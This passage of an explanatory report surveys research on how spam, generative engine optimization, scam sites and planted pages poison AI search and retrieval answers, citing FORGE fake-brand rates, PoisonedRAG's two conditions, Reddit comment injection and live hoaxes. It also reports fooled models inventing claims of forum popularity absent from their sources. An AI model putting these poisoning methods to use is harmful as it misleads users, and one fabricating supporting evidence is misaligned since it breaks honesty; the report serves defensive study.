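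A rough calculation suggests that correctness could explain only part of the preference for spam pages. If a ranker chose pages on correctness alone, and correct pages were spread evenly across the questions, a spam page would be 67/52, or about 1.3, times as likely as a real page to be chosen. That is well short of 2.1 or 3.2. But a ranker might also favour other kinds of quality, such as answering the question more directly or covering more of it.

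The keywords are the most likely explanation for the results with BM25, which gives extra weight to rare words. They came from pages that Google had already ranked highly for the same question. In the paired tests, where nobody added keywords, BM25 usually ranked human text higher.

GPT-5-nano's weight is harder to interpret because the same model wrote the pages, ranked them and answered from them. Żatuchin's result makes it less likely that the model preferred its own writing, but the models in that analysis were older. A general preference for machine text could also have raised the weight. Nobody reran the experiment with a different model as the ranker, or with human-written pages matched for quality and keywords.

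The adversarial run is the best evidence that machine authorship alone doesn't make a page rank highly. GPT-5-nano wrote those pages too, yet as a ranker it almost never picked them. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the ranker detecting and suppressing bad content. But BM25, which can't judge whether a page is true, also picked an adversarial page only about a third as often as a real one when there were equal numbers of each. The adversarial pages must therefore have matched the queries less well, regardless of any errors they contained. If an attacker had copied the keywords and structure of the real pages, as the spam generator did, the adversarial pages might have ranked much higher.

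Nobody can calculate a preference weight for a live product, but researchers can compare two products that answer the same questions, because the unknown pool odds cancel out if both draw on the same pages. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the odds that a cited page was machine-written were about five times as high for Copilot as for ChatGPT. Some of that gap may exist because the two products search different indexes or write different queries. The gap suggests that a search product's design strongly affects how much machine text reaches its answers, but it doesn't show whether either product favours such text.

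### What "collapse" means if accuracy holds

Yu and colleagues define retrieval collapse as a two-stage process in which machine-written pages first take over the search results, and false or low-quality pages then get in. Their spam run shows the first stage under artificial conditions. But the adversarial run started again from ten real pages, so it didn't test whether the first stage leads to the second. The experiment also didn't feed any answers back into the pool as new pages.

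Accuracy didn't collapse in either run. With spam in the pool, it stayed between about 68% and 71%. With adversarial pages and BM25, it fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, even though the answering model cited almost none of those pages. They may have lowered accuracy by displacing better pages, but the drop could also be chance. When GPT-5-nano was the ranker, it kept out nearly all the adversarial pages, so the answering model saw almost the same ten real pages in every round, yet accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0%.

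"Collapse" therefore describes where the evidence came from. By the last round of the spam run, about four in five retrieved pages were machine-written, all mixed from the same ten originals. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how varied the pages were, but 20 pages made from ten sources can't provide evidence from more than those ten.

Losing independent sources makes agreement between pages less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that each page has a 10% chance of being wrong. If three people checked the facts separately, the chance that their pages all make the same mistake is at most one in a thousand, so an answer they agree on is very unlikely to be wrong. If the three pages are rewrites of one guide, the chance that all three are wrong is still one in ten. Both sets would score the same on an accuracy test, because the average page in each is right 90% of the time. But a reader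 or model that treats agreement as confirmation would be far too confident in the second set.

Corrections also become harder to find. In the NAVER experiment, all ten real pages reached the answering model before any spam was added. By the last round with BM25, fewer than two of the ten did. If the publisher of one real page had fixed an error at that point, the corrected page would have had about a one in five chance of reaching the model, while the spam pages made from the old version would still have contained the mistake. A neutral ranker would have raised the corrected page's chance only to one in three.

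## What do marketing and fraud do to AI answers?

The NAVER researchers made their spam by telling a model to act as a search marketer. Real marketers have spent decades learning how to rank pages higher in search engines, and many now want their clients named in AI answers.

### From search spam to GEO

For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues monitored the results of 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year to measure how much marketing reaches ordinary search results. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader buys something through them. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text. Google's ranking updates reduced the spam, though mostly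 for a short time.

A page with affiliate links can still give good advice, but its owner earns nothing by advising readers to keep what they have. An AI system that uses the same search results starts with these pages. The study covers only product reviews, so it is weak evidence about other subjects, and it lasted a year, which is too short to answer the question in its title.

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization (GEO) in a 2024 paper of that name, and tested whether a website could win a larger share of an AI answer by changing its own text. They had a model answer a query from the top five Google results, then rewrote one of the five pages and had the model answer again. Their main measure of visibility was the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited the page, with more weight for sentences near the start. Adding quotations, statistics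 and references raised visibility by up to about 40%. Repeating keywords, a standard trick of older search spam, did little or nothing.

The rewritten page was always one of the five that the model read, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how often a page gets retrieved. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* points out that research on GEO largely takes retrieval for granted. Getting a page retrieved is hard enough to support a conventional search-marketing industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

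### Why GEO pays

A model can write a product review for almost nothing, so a campaign can make money even if most of its pages fail. A place in a chatbot's answer is also worth more than a place in a list of links, because a user who asks for five brands may see only those five, rather than the dozens they might find by opening several links. The promotion is also unlabeled. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) observes that search engines usually put advertising in marked links beside the results, but GEO can hide it in the answer itself.

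Marketers don't need a well-known website of their own, because anyone with an account can post on forums, question-and-answer sites and blog platforms. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, note that search engines retrieve such pages based on the host site's reputation. In the results they collected for 225 Chinese shopping queries, at least 52% of the top-ranked pages were user-written, compared with 23% of all the pages.

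Wang Dingtao, an industry association official interviewed by Beijing Youth Daily, said many GEO clients are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on the big platforms. Sellers of health products, therapeutic devices and cosmetics are especially keen on GEO, because their margins are high and their industries' standards are weak. A GEO provider asks a chatbot for recommendations before and after the campaign, and treats the client's appearance in the later answers as basic proof of delivery.

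Much GEO is legitimate. A kettle maker that publishes accurate dimensions in a form that models can easily quote helps people shopping for a kettle. GEO becomes deceptive when a page misleads readers about the product or about who is speaking, as with the invented hospital doctors that the newspaper describes. Between the two are accurate articles with a hidden sponsor and "best kettle" lists that kettle makers write themselves. A model that reads only the text may be unable to tell these cases apart, because an invented statistic looks just like a real one.

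### The fitness tracker that didn't exist

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television demonstrated this deception on its annual consumer-rights gala. TechRepublic's *China Probe*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a system called Liqing automatically published large numbers of expert reviews, industry rankings and user comments about a nonexistent fitness tracker, the Apollo-9. According to China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026), an industry insider working with the broadcaster had bought the software openly on a Chinese shopping site. A popular chatbot recommended the tracker within hours, and several were recommending it three days later.

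Unlike Ray's invented Google update, the Apollo-9 had to compete with many genuine reviews of other trackers, but it still appeared in AI answers. A television demonstration with one product can't show how often such campaigns succeed, though. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that when researchers planted made-up topics, four AI search tools cited one of them within a week, but most of the others failed.

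*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) describes warnings from Chinese regulators and experts after the broadcast. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Beijing Youth Daily that the operators had doctored the reference material given to the model, not the model itself, although the word "poisoning" can suggest otherwise. The model can easily present a claim as a consensus if it appears many times in that material, neatly formatted and apparently from many sources.

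The trade continued after the publicity, but by June, the newspaper found, providers had stopped offering to influence models' answers and were selling "source management" and more accurate brand recognition instead. In October the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that its new search service would filter out GEO manipulation. The commentator 寻空 (2026) replied in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that announcing a filter doesn't prove the filter can recognise every kind of manipulation.

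### FORGE: one brand name changed

Luo and Chen built a benchmark called FORGE to measure how models handle polluted pages returned by a search. They chose 225 products and services, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen, and in April 2026 saved ten pages from a live search for each. On each of the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with the same made-up one. They left the address, rank and the rest of the text unchanged. A model then read all ten pages and answered a request such as "recommend the five screen protectors most worth buying".

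The researchers counted a model as fooled if a fake brand's name appeared in its final answer. This could include answers that warned against the brand, but 99% of the fooled answers put the name in the numbered list of recommendations, and the researchers found no genuine warnings among the suspicious cases they inspected. The fake brands appeared in none of the 275 answers based on unaltered pages, but in 43% of the 2,700 answers with three altered pages.

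| Model | Fooled | Fake brand listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 25% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 45% |
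| Ministral-3R | 73.8% | 53% |

More capable models weren't reliably safer. The fake brands fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Language mattered less. In a smaller English version of the test, eight of the twelve models scored within ten percentage points of their Chinese results.

Luo and Chen also tried altering a single page. When that page ranked first, it fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time and the most resistant one 2% of the time. When it ranked second to tenth, the average across models was only 1% to 4%. This test covered six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and only one product category, electronics. Electronics were among the hardest products to fake in the main test, so one page might do more damage in a search for restaurants.

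Since FORGE begins after retrieval, its rates are only the second half of a calculation:

chance of a fake recommendation = chance that the fake page reaches first place × chance that the model then recommends the product

If an operator reached first place for one question in 20, for example, and fooled the AI in 27% of those cases, about 1.4% of all answers would contain a fake recommendation. FORGE didn't measure how often operators reach first place.

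### Why some fakes work better than others

The three altered pages fooled models in 82% of tests on restaurants and other dining, about 60% on personal services and supplements, and 23% on phones and computers. Luo and Chen attribute these differences to how much information models already have about the real brands. They asked six models for recommendations without giving them any pages, then measured the overlap between each pair of lists as the number of brands on both divided by the number on either. The more the lists overlapped in a category, the less often the altered pages fooled the models (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories).

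Prior knowledge is a plausible explanation, but the pages also differed. Each set of ten dining pages had about nine different leading brands, compared with about seven for phones and computers. A fake brand that led three pages would therefore often be the most repeated name in a restaurant search, while a real brand might match it in a phone search. Some models may have chosen the most frequent name, whatever they knew about the market.

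Luo and Chen tested two of the open-weight models with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that some models write before answering. With reasoning, the fakes fooled Qwen3.5-9B 18 percentage points more often and GLM-4.6V-Flash 9 points more often. Yet when models mentioned the fake brand and then rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they were fooled. Perhaps only long reasoning helps, or perhaps models reason longer when they are already likely to reject the brand.

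Fooled models also invented evidence. In the screen-protector test, the altered pages contained a fake brand called Langyu. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second and wrote that technical communities often recommended it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked it first and wrote that user forums frequently named it as a first choice. Neither claim about communities or forums was in the altered pages. Across the six open-weight models, such claims of popularity were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers where the model was fooled as in answers where it wasn't. Some of that gap may be due to the subjects, since restaurant recommendations tend to mention popularity anyway. But a shopper who reads a claim about forum users could reasonably think the model had found real customers.

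### Four defences and their costs

Luo and Chen tried four ways of stopping the fakes.

| Defence | Effect on fake brands | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands | Fooled rate rose by 10.5 points on average | More fakes in the answers |
| Keep only brands the model would have named without any pages | Removed about 95% | Lost 68% of real recommendations |
| Keep only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | Removed about 90% | Lost 63% of real recommendations |
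| Put editorial pages first and user-written pages last | Fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | No real recommendations removed |

The sceptical prompt backfired most on the six closed models, which are available only through their developers. Their fooled rate rose by 24 percentage points on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 44. The open-weight models improved slightly. Luo and Chen think the warning, like reasoning, made models examine a name they would otherwise have ignored.

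The two filters remove what people most need from a search. If a model can recommend only brands it already knows, it can't tell anyone about a restaurant that opened last month. The rule requiring four pages also tends to exclude brands that few people have reviewed. It blocked the fake brand in this test because that brand was on only three pages, but an operator with four would satisfy the rule.

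Moving user-written pages to the bottom removed only about a sixth of the fakes, but the test may underestimate how well this works. Luo and Chen altered the top three pages regardless of who had published them, and only about a third of those pages were user-written. The reordering did not lower an altered news article, which could even move up. Real operators can post on a forum far more easily than they can rewrite a newspaper's website, so the reordering might work better against forum spam than it did in FORGE. It would also push honest forum advice down.

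### Manipulation through Reddit

An operator who can't get a new page to rank first can add a comment to a page that already does. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech, studies this tactic against deep-research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches and then write a long report. The team put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open agents and found that the same few user-written pages kept appearing in the results, even though running varied searches should protect the agents from any one bad page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

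The team intercepted search results on the way to the agent and added a sentence to one of them, without posting anything on the real Reddit. In one test, the sentence praised a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin. The agent's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

Adding as few as 13 words to a text could be enough to get AI agents to mention a promoted name. Agents retrieved the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, and when they did, they mentioned the name 38% to 51% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives mentions in roughly 22% to 39% of all runs. Manipulation succeeded less often in a trial of 460 questions about risky supplements, where altering one page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

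These results come from a simulation. On the real site, a moderator might delete the comment before any search engine copied it. The team couldn't run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents without putting false text on the live web, but they found that 12% of the citations from Google's agent led to user-written pages. Excluding all such pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, because they contain much of the useful first-hand experience.

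Separate evidence suggests that marketers are already trying this. A moderator of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about self-experimentation, described a suspected case in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about their cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks drug doses. Once the thread had replies, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and bots supplied some of the comments. Reddit told 404 Media that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove a human runs them. Neither the moderator's account nor Reddit's reply shows how often such posts change an AI answer.

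### Scam shops and fake support contacts

Fraudsters have more to gain than marketers, because they can take a buyer's money without supplying a product. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiting, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it.

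Podqi has a commercial reason to find a problem, and it defined "risky" broadly. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, explains that the term covered impostor shops, suspected sellers of counterfeits, abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could later take over, and sites that a chatbot mentioned only to warn the shopper. About 9% of all 6,795 answers contained a risky site, and about 5% recommended one.

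Some of these errors began with the model. Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky addresses in 16% of answers, and chatbots sometimes hallucinated regional sites for brands that had none. An invented address can become a trap if someone registers it. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so any single figure will soon be out of date. Podqi used scripted questions, and its results can't show how many shoppers clicked a link or lost money.

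The security company Netcraft found a much lower rate when it counted only malicious links. In June 2026 it asked four AI search products how to reach the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers, or about 50. In one answer, the first link from Microsoft's Copilot led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. The stricter definition probably explains much of the difference from Podqi's 9%. The choice of brands probably does too, since Podqi found that risky links were about half as common for well-known companies. But a fake bank page can do more financial harm than a shop selling fake handbags, because someone who enters their password there can lose their savings.

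Netcraft, which sells protection against such sites, says its 2025 tests mostly turned up unused addresses that models had invented, whereas the 2026 links led to sites that attackers controlled. It also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines blocked 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks. Methods designed for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers, though that rate may still be low.

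Scammers can exploit a company's collapse. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its buyer, Next, kept no separate website for the brand. This left a data void, because people kept searching for the brand but no official site remained to compete with fakes. The scam-checking service Ask Silver then found that ChatGPT was linking to copies of the old online shop, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). ChatGPT also linked to fake versions of Dunelm, a home-furnishings retailer that still has its own site.

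Fraudsters can also publish their own phone number as a company's helpline. The marketing agency Seer Interactive checked the support numbers that seven AI models gave in response to 178 questions about brands. According to its *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, 64% of the numbers matched the brand's own customer-service page. That average is hard to reconcile with the agency's results for individual models, which were all higher, ranging from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini.

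The 36% doesn't measure fraud, because a number that doesn't match may be old or belong to another department. The sources the models cited are a more direct sign of the risk. The agency found that 59% of them were third-party sites such as GetHuman, a directory of customer-service contacts. These sites can carry numbers that are outdated or supplied by scammers, and a brand can't correct them as easily as it can its own page.

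## How few planted pages does it take to make an AI repeat a falsehood?

In corpus poisoning, an attacker tries to make an AI system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. This is more specific than getting fake brands into shopping answers, where they mostly appeared as one name among several. In laboratory tests, one to five short texts per question are often enough, even in a corpus of millions. On the live web, researchers and journalists have succeeded with one to three posts, though mostly on subjects that nobody had written about before.

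### The two conditions

Most later work builds on an experiment by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) in *PoisonedRAG*. They took questions with a single correct answer, such as who runs OpenAI, and chose a false answer to each, such as Tim Cook. They then added short texts to the corpus to support each false answer. Their attacker couldn't see the rest of the corpus or use the answering model, and in the main version knew nothing about the retriever.

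A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must select it for the target question, and the model must give the target answer after reading it. To show that both conditions matter, the team also tested texts written to meet only one, using questions people had typed into Google. Texts that only matched the question took every place in the model's context but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Texts that only made the false claim took about half the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Texts written to do both succeeded 97% of the time.

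| Source of questions | Texts in corpus | Correct answers before the attack | Target answers after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO (Bing searches) | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

These results are for 100 questions from each source, with five planted texts per question and Google's PaLM 2 answering. Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave the target answer at least 88% of the time. The attack worked just as well on a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages.

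A planted text only has to outrank the few others that closely match the question, so corpus size matters less than it seems to. For each question, the attacker planted five texts and the system passed five to the model. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the texts the model received were planted, so for at least about 80% of questions, it received no genuine text. When the researchers let the system retrieve more than five texts, the model also received genuine ones, and the attack worked less often.

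More elaborate systems resisted somewhat better. Two that assess retrieved texts before relying on them gave the target answer 73% to 87% of the time. An agent that could search repeatedly gave it 52% to 72% of the time.

### From five texts to one

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested planting one text per question, which leaves the model with four genuine ones. On Natural Questions, the original method succeeded only 52% to 69% of the time across four GPT models. The retriever found the planted text 99% of the time, so the method was failing at the second condition, getting the model to repeat the falsehood. A newer method that focused on that condition succeeded 85% to 97% of the time, and did about as well when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five.

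The models in that test, such as GPT-4o, are now old. But the newer GPT-5 also lost most of its accuracy on Shah and Ozgur's invented internets when they put one false article at the top of the first search results. Because they placed the article there themselves, their test covers only the second condition. GPT-5 barely searched more with the false article present, averaging 6.6 searches and page reads per question instead of 6.5. The models also stayed confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, although this was a small sample from one of the four invented worlds.

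Some attacks fail in systems built more like commercial ones. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, point out that many earlier tests retrieved whole documents and had no reranker. Cutting a planted text into chunks can separate the part that matches the question from the part that makes the false claim. They measured the damage with a ratio:

signal retention = relevance score of the best chunk / relevance score of the whole document

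Nie and colleagues estimate that a chunk needs a ratio of about 0.7 to get past a reranker reliably. With the smallest chunks they tested, the typical ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, and all 100 planted documents fell short. But the original PoisonedRAG texts were only a few dozen words long and would probably have fitted into one chunk, so this weakness may apply mainly to longer documents. Nie and colleagues also built an attack that accounts for chunking, and only 7% of its documents fell short.

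*ToxicRAG* (2026) describes another attack that plants one document per question, and it keeps the same two conditions. It counts retrieval of any planted document as a hit, so it may overstate how often the intended one reached the model.

### How the web differs from the laboratory

In laboratory tests, attackers add their pages directly to the index. On the web, a planted page has to be found by a crawler, pass spam filters, and rank above pages that have accumulated links for years. A 97% success rate in the laboratory therefore doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a page indexed and ranked, which may be the hardest part of an attack.

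Laboratory attackers also know the exact question, whereas real users phrase things in their own way and AI search systems often rewrite the query again. But the attack still usually worked when Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions after the texts were in place. Their success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

A third difference is competition between attackers. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cites benchmarks suggesting that success rates measured with one attacker can be misleading when there are several. If five weedkiller companies all plant pages for the same question, they can't all get the top recommendation.

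Other differences make the web easier to poison. In the standard tests, the corpus contains genuine texts that answer each question, but in a data void, where little has been published on a topic, a planted page may be the only relevant one. Attackers can also plant pages on a well-known site. The site's reputation may help a lot in a live search engine, but it made no difference to the retrievers in these experiments.

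Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how easily ordinary users can publish on those respected sites. They put 120 questions to ten AI search services and listed the sites that each cited most. On average, about eight of a service's ten most cited sites let ordinary users publish. The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 such sites. Of these, 15 posed only low or medium obstacles to both steps, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay.

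The choice of site made a large difference. For five little-known travel destinations, Liu and colleagues published matching articles on a site that AI services often cited and on one they rarely or never cited. The first citation or repeated detail came from the often-cited site every time. The best result for the other sites took 20 posts, and 40 posts on the team's own WordPress site produced nothing within a week.

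### A field test on ten AI search services

In their main field test, Liu and colleagues invented ten harmless topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a photography project. They posted one article about each on YouTube, the Chinese portal Sohu and the Chinese programmers' site CSDN. Each article contained made-up names or figures, called markers, that the team could recognise in an answer. For a week, the team asked all ten services three questions a day about each topic, which produced 2,100 answers. Of these, 32.4% cited a planted page and 28.8% repeated a marker.

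| Invented topic | Answers citing a planted page | Answers repeating a marker | Services that cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 |
| Bookstore | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 |
| Television show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 |
| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 |
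| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 |
| Scented storage box | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The storage box seems to have failed because the services misread its name and searched for something else. For the other topics, the averages combine services that cited the posts regularly with services that never did. The eight services that cited the photography project did so in about 73% of their answers, including those from the days before they first found it.

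An answer can repeat a marker without endorsing it. One that mentioned an invented figure to question it would still count. Liu and colleagues say they measured citations and markers, not whether anyone would have been persuaded.

DeepSeek cited none of the ten topics, while Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the most. The percentages for each service come from a smaller trial, in which the team posted 27 articles about three topics on nine sites. One topic was an invented engineering concept. The counts in the next table start on the day each service first cited an article about this concept, so they exclude the time the service took to find the posts.

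| Service | Main web ecosystem | Answers counted | Cited a planted page | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | English | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Google AI | English | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | English | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | English | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Yuanbao | Chinese | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Doubao | Chinese | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | Chinese | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | Chinese | 25 | 64% | 48% |
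| Qwen | Chinese | 0 | none | none |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | 0 | none | none |

Two of the six Chinese services never cited the concept, though as a group they look more vulnerable here. Over the whole week, the four English services produced 65 answers that cited a planted page, 30 of them from Grok, and the six Chinese services produced 64. The English services therefore cited the pages more often per service, but the Chinese services repeated more of the invented details, with 45 answers containing a marker against 21.

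This is weak evidence of national differences, because a post that reaches one service may never reach another. Seven of the nine sites carrying the posts were Chinese, and Chinese and English services draw largely on separate sets of sites. Some services also cite their owners' sites unusually often. About a quarter of Doubao's citations went to sites belonging to its owner, ByteDance, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from other services.

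This might also explain why DeepSeek repeated no falsehoods in the test. Its 20 most cited sites supplied only about 21% of its citations, compared with 71% for Wenxin, so posts planted on a few sites were less likely to reach it. The test does not show that DeepSeek read the posts and recognised them as false.

Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day of the trial, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later.

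In a separate test, the team paid a GEO seller $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The seller published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one and repeated its markers. One purchase checked on one service is little evidence of how often paid campaigns work, but it shows that the buyer needs no technical skill.

### Bixonimania and the hot-dog champion

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. They uploaded two fake studies as preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. Tangermann summarises Nature's April 2026 account in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

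The papers stated that they were made up, so anyone who read them through would have known. According to Mind Matters, the acknowledgements also thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy and credited the funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in The Simpsons.

Within weeks, chatbots were describing the condition as real. The Slop's *Researchers invented fake disease AI believed every word* reports that Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, Google's Gemini advised users to see an eye doctor, and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people. A system that splits papers into chunks may have given its model a clinical-sounding passage without the acknowledgements. The model may also have generated details from the condition's medical-sounding name, so some false details may not have come from the preprints.

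Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Osmanovic Thunström compared preprints to tabloids, because anything can end up there, and told a podcast that she hadn't expected AI systems to take them so seriously. A preprint server is another host whose reputation makes whatever people upload seem more credible.

Human readers then accepted the falsehood. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as legitimate sources in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. Their paper described bixonimania as an emerging form of a real condition that darkens the skin around the eyes. Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after Nature asked about it. Until then, anyone checking a chatbot's claim about bixonimania could have found support in a peer-reviewed article.

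BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a lighter test in February 2026. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) says he spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal site that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Claude did not. His single page succeeded where 40 WordPress posts by Liu and colleagues had failed. Those posts described real places that other people had written about, whereas Google's data showed no search interest in Germain's subject, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

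### Is it easier to invent a subject than to overturn a fact?

The evidence suggests that it is much easier to make an AI repeat a falsehood about a topic with little existing coverage. Liu and colleagues asked equally often about an invented concept, an invented keyboard, and the widely discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Of the 176 answers that cited a planted page, 129 were about the concept, 31 were about the keyboard, and 16 were about junior programmers. The keyboard was as new as the concept, but a question about which keyboard to buy also brings up pages about real ones, so a new name doesn't guarantee a lack of competing pages. With only one topic of each kind, Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of existing coverage from other differences between the topics.

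A laboratory experiment isolates that effect better. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 13 attacks on standard collections, repeated after adding more texts that contained the correct answers. With the added texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. (The starting rates are lower than in the original experiment, which used other models.) On Natural Questions, the score for retrieving planted texts fell by only about half, much less than the success rate. The added texts therefore seem to have pushed some planted texts out of the results and also made the model less likely to rely on those that remained.

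Adding correct texts didn't always protect the answer. After Zhang and colleagues added them in a test on Natural Questions, one version of the newer attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* still succeeded 50% of the time, down from 88%. That paper itself reports a success rate of about 80% in a similar test. The protection probably depends on how many correct texts reach the model and how directly they answer the question.

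True pages can't help if the model doesn't read them or gives them too little weight. In the invented internets built by Shah and Ozgur, several independent articles supported each correct answer and usually only one contradicted it, but GPT-5 got most answers wrong when the false article came first. GPT-5 had no prior knowledge of these invented worlds to check the articles against. Prior knowledge is only a partial defence, though, because the models in *ClashEval* often dropped a correct answer after reading a document that contradicted it.

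An invented subject has neither defence, because no true pages exist and the model has learned nothing about it. Some real subjects are briefly in almost the same position, such as a company founded last week or an accident that happened this morning. A falsehood about one of these could do much more harm than a fake hot-dog title. But Liu and colleagues avoided health, finance, politics and public safety for ethical reasons, and their success rates may not apply there, because services might filter such subjects more strictly or reliable outlets might cover them within hours.

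A data void can close when someone writes about the hoax. By 25 February, Grok was describing Germain's article as a deliberate fake and explaining how he had done it, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Bixonimania had much less publicity before Nature's report. When Nature asked ChatGPT about it in March 2026, nearly two years after the preprints appeared, the chatbot described the condition as probably made up, but a few days later described it as real. Both hoaxers wanted people to find out, whereas someone planting a falsehood for profit would have no reason to publish a correction.

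## Do states and political groups steer chatbots through planted sources?

Germain's hot-dog hoax took one person 20 minutes, but a government can publish thousands of pages a day. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, the French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. A report in the AI Incident Database describes 150 domains that targeted 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites produce no reporting of their own. They republish material from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

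According to Riddle, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, found that the sites attract almost no genuine traffic and concluded that their main purpose is to feed propaganda into AI systems. Researchers call this tactic LLM (large language model) grooming. The lack of readers is weak evidence of that purpose, because the operators may simply be running a wasteful campaign. The Cipher Brief describes more direct evidence of Russian intentions: leaked documents about shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. The documents don't show whether the plan worked.

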